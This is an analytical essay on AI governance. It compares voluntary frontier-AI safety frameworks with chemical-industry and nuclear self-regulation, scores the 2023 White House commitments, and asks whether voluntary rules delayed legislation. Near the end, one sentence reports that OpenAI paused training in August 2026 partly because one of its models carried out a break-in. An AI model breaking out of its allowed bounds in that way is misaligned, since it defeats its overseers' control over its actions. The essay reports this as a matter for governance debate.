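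There is little direct evidence that researchers tone down their conclusions to keep their access, and METR's public criticism of Anthropic in May 2026 is evidence against it. Some do moderate their proposals because they think stricter ones would backfire. Karnofsky, for example, wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain". He argues that staff who must build a safeguard they find unreasonable will satisfy the letter of the rule and come to dislike safety work in general. He wrote this as an Anthropic employee, so a critic could say that he has adopted his employer's view, though it is also a sensible guess about how organisations behave. Outsiders can't tell whether a researcher is asking for less because more would backfire or because they are afraid of losing access.

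Regulators depend on companies as well. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who lack expertise seek it from those who have it, and that the dominant technology companies have their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a similar worry in arguing against a central government regulator, which it expects would face pressure from AI developers and from many groups whose livelihoods AI threatens, including teachers, lawyers and media companies. If both are right, officials need advice from people with no stake in the outcome, which is a reason for more independent research.

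### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

The US chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical association's stated reasons for the programme included showing legislators that the industry could police itself, which might help it avoid regulation (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members adopted six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but did not say how much pollution a company should cut. Companies assessed their own progress without required outside checks. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never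 expelled a member for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using legally required US reports of toxic releases. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and in some statistical models they improved more slowly.

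King and Lenox advise caution about the slower improvement because it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later found clearer harm in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using a better method for handling firms' choice to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across all the plants in their study was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress.

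Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found that membership improved firms' safety records. A plausible explanation is that an accident is expensive for the company that has it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If AI developers behave similarly, their voluntary policies will work better against failures that lose them customers than against dangers that fall mostly on others.

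The programme may also have had benefits that a comparison of members with non-members would not show. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and non-members began improving faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned the public's attention to non-members. If so, members would have gained protection from criticism while non-members did the extra work.

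The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US utilities set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. It sends teams to inspect its members' plants, and the inspectors include staff from other utilities. INPO has twice shown its findings on a plant to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents, and King and Lenox draw on his work to explain how it differed from Responsible Care:

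| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 160 members by 1996 | Fewer than Responsible Care | A small group, with six in the White House Accord |
| Competition | Ordinary commercial competition | Reduced by government regulation | Intense |
| Outside checks | Not required | Inspections by INPO, with the NRC behind it | Some reviews, with auditors promised under the Accord |
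| Penalties | Expulsion, never used | The NRC could shut a plant | Fines and market bans in the EU, fines in California, none under the Accord |

Frontier AI has few companies, as nuclear power did, but they compete much harder. The United States has no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for frontier AI. The EU's AI Office could play that role if it had enough staff, but only for models on the European market.

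King and Lenox suspected that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry and know enough to judge a company's performance. METR and a few other groups may know enough in some areas, but they cannot penalise companies. AI also has no equivalent of the public data on toxic releases that King and Lenox needed in order to show that Responsible Care was failing. A similar study of AI companies would have to rely largely on what the companies choose to publish.

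Responsible Care later became stricter, making independent certification compulsory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal report credits his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme. King has a personal stake in that claim, but if the report is right, two outsiders improved an industry's self-regulation by publishing evidence that it did not work, without needing to help write the rules.

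### What companies did with their promises of 2023

The Biden White House secured eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangers, protecting model weights and reporting on models' limits. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two people independently scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

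The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

These scores measure disclosure more than compliance. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they had done, and publishing details of a security system could help a thief. A company with excellent but secret security would have scored zero. Other marks were too generous, because companies that made no audio or image models could get full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. Some promises were also too vague to test properly. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations,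 although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. King and Lenox found the opposite in the chemical industry, where worse performers were more likely to join. But they measured emissions, while Wang and colleagues measured published evidence, which large companies with policy teams are good at producing.

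The scores also can't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI, for instance, had arranged outside testing of GPT-4 before it signed. The White House created no way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report on each promise, perhaps after six months, and state what they would not have done without it. Such reports would be self-interested, but they would give outside researchers specific claims to check.

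### Did voluntary rules delay the law?

GovAI's reviewers believe that company safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. If so, Christiano was right that the frameworks would help regulation, although Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has largely given up hope of that. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the laws do only part of what was hoped for in 2023. They require developers to write and follow safety frameworks, but mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. The hope was for laws that would also stop a developer whose safeguards were inadequate.

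California's recent AI legislation is consistent with both views. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which covers safety frameworks. Supporters of companies' own frameworks can argue that these policies made SB 53 possible, while critics can argue that they made a milder law look sufficient. Nobody has shown that the companies' frameworks caused the veto.

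In Washington, the critics have more evidence. Constantin describes a pattern in which proposed reviews of AI models went from binding to voluntary after contact with industry. Duball calls the Accord a stopgap in place of federal legislation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center responded to the Accord by arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the current race could reduce the risks. But Trump opposes federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked on it, so a federal law was unlikely even without the Accord, and the Accord may have delayed very little.

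Even a real delay might be worth accepting if the voluntary policies reduced enough risk in the meantime. Suppose that AI carries 10 units of risk a year, that voluntary policies cut this to 8, and that a law would cut it to 4. Without the policies, the law arrives after three years, and the total over six years is 42 units. The policies could affect the date of the law in several ways:

| Effect of the policies on the law | Years with policies only | Years with the law | Total risk over six years |
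|---|---|---|---|
| One year earlier | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| No change | 3 | 3 | 36 |
| One year later | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Two years later | 5 | 1 | 44 |

In this example, the policies are worth having unless they delay the law by more than a year and a half. With weaker policies or a stronger law, a shorter delay would cancel the benefit. So a researcher whose work leads to a policy that makes a company safer can still make things worse overall if the policy delays the law.

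Some governance research would be useful even if companies broke every promise. A comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes METR's strategy as continually working out how dangerous current AI systems are, while staying "boring and neutral". If political support for regulation grows, perhaps after a serious incident, lawmakers would have better evidence to act on. This only partly answers the charge that METR's work depends on self-regulation, because METR still gets much of its evidence through companies' cooperation.

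### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Both readings predict that companies will publish frameworks, thank researchers and sign pledges, so these tell an observer very little. Four other kinds of behaviour are more informative:

| Behaviour | If the research reduces risk | If it mainly lends credibility |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on safeguards | Companies pay for measures that slow their work or annoy customers | Companies choose cheap measures or ones they had already planned |
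| Releases | A bad test result sometimes delays or stops a release | Thresholds or tests change before they can cause a delay |
| Outside findings | Reviewers publish criticism and keep their access | Companies block critical reviews or stop cooperating |
| Lobbying | Companies support laws that would hold them to their own pledges | Companies cite their pledges as a reason not to legislate |

Anthropic's spending on jailbreak filters is fairly good evidence that the influence reduces risk. The record on delaying releases is worse. The clearest delay came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, partly because of a break-in by one of its models. Anthropic has rewritten several thresholds as its models approached them. It gave technical reasons, some of them good, so a changed threshold is suspicious only if the company can't explain why the old one was wrong. Outside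 researchers could make such changes easier to judge by recording, before a model is tested, which results they think should stop its release.

METR's critical review, published in May 2026, is the best evidence of how Anthropic responds to outside findings, because Anthropic allowed its publication and METR went on to review part of the next report. But the review came months after the model's release, and an equally critical review before release would be a harder test of the company.

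Companies' lobbying may be the most revealing evidence, because they couldn't rewrite a law as they can their own promises. Anthropic's position has changed since 2024, when Amodei warned against legislating too early. In November 2026 he proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. Anthropic has begun to follow parts of this proposal voluntarily. The proposal is evidence against the idea that Anthropic uses its own policies only to avoid legislation, though a company has less to lose from a law if it already follows the rules. Earlier that year, GovAI's reviewers argued that Anthropic was doing less to promote regulation than its own reasoning required.

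Meta's record points the other way, since Mark Zuckerberg objected to a national AI regulator a month before he drafted the voluntary Accord.

A general proposal is also easier to support than a bill that could realistically pass. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favour regulation in public are much less supportive in private. To test Anthropic's position, researchers would need to know which amendments the company sought to a specific bill, and whether they would have made its own pledges harder or easier to abandon.
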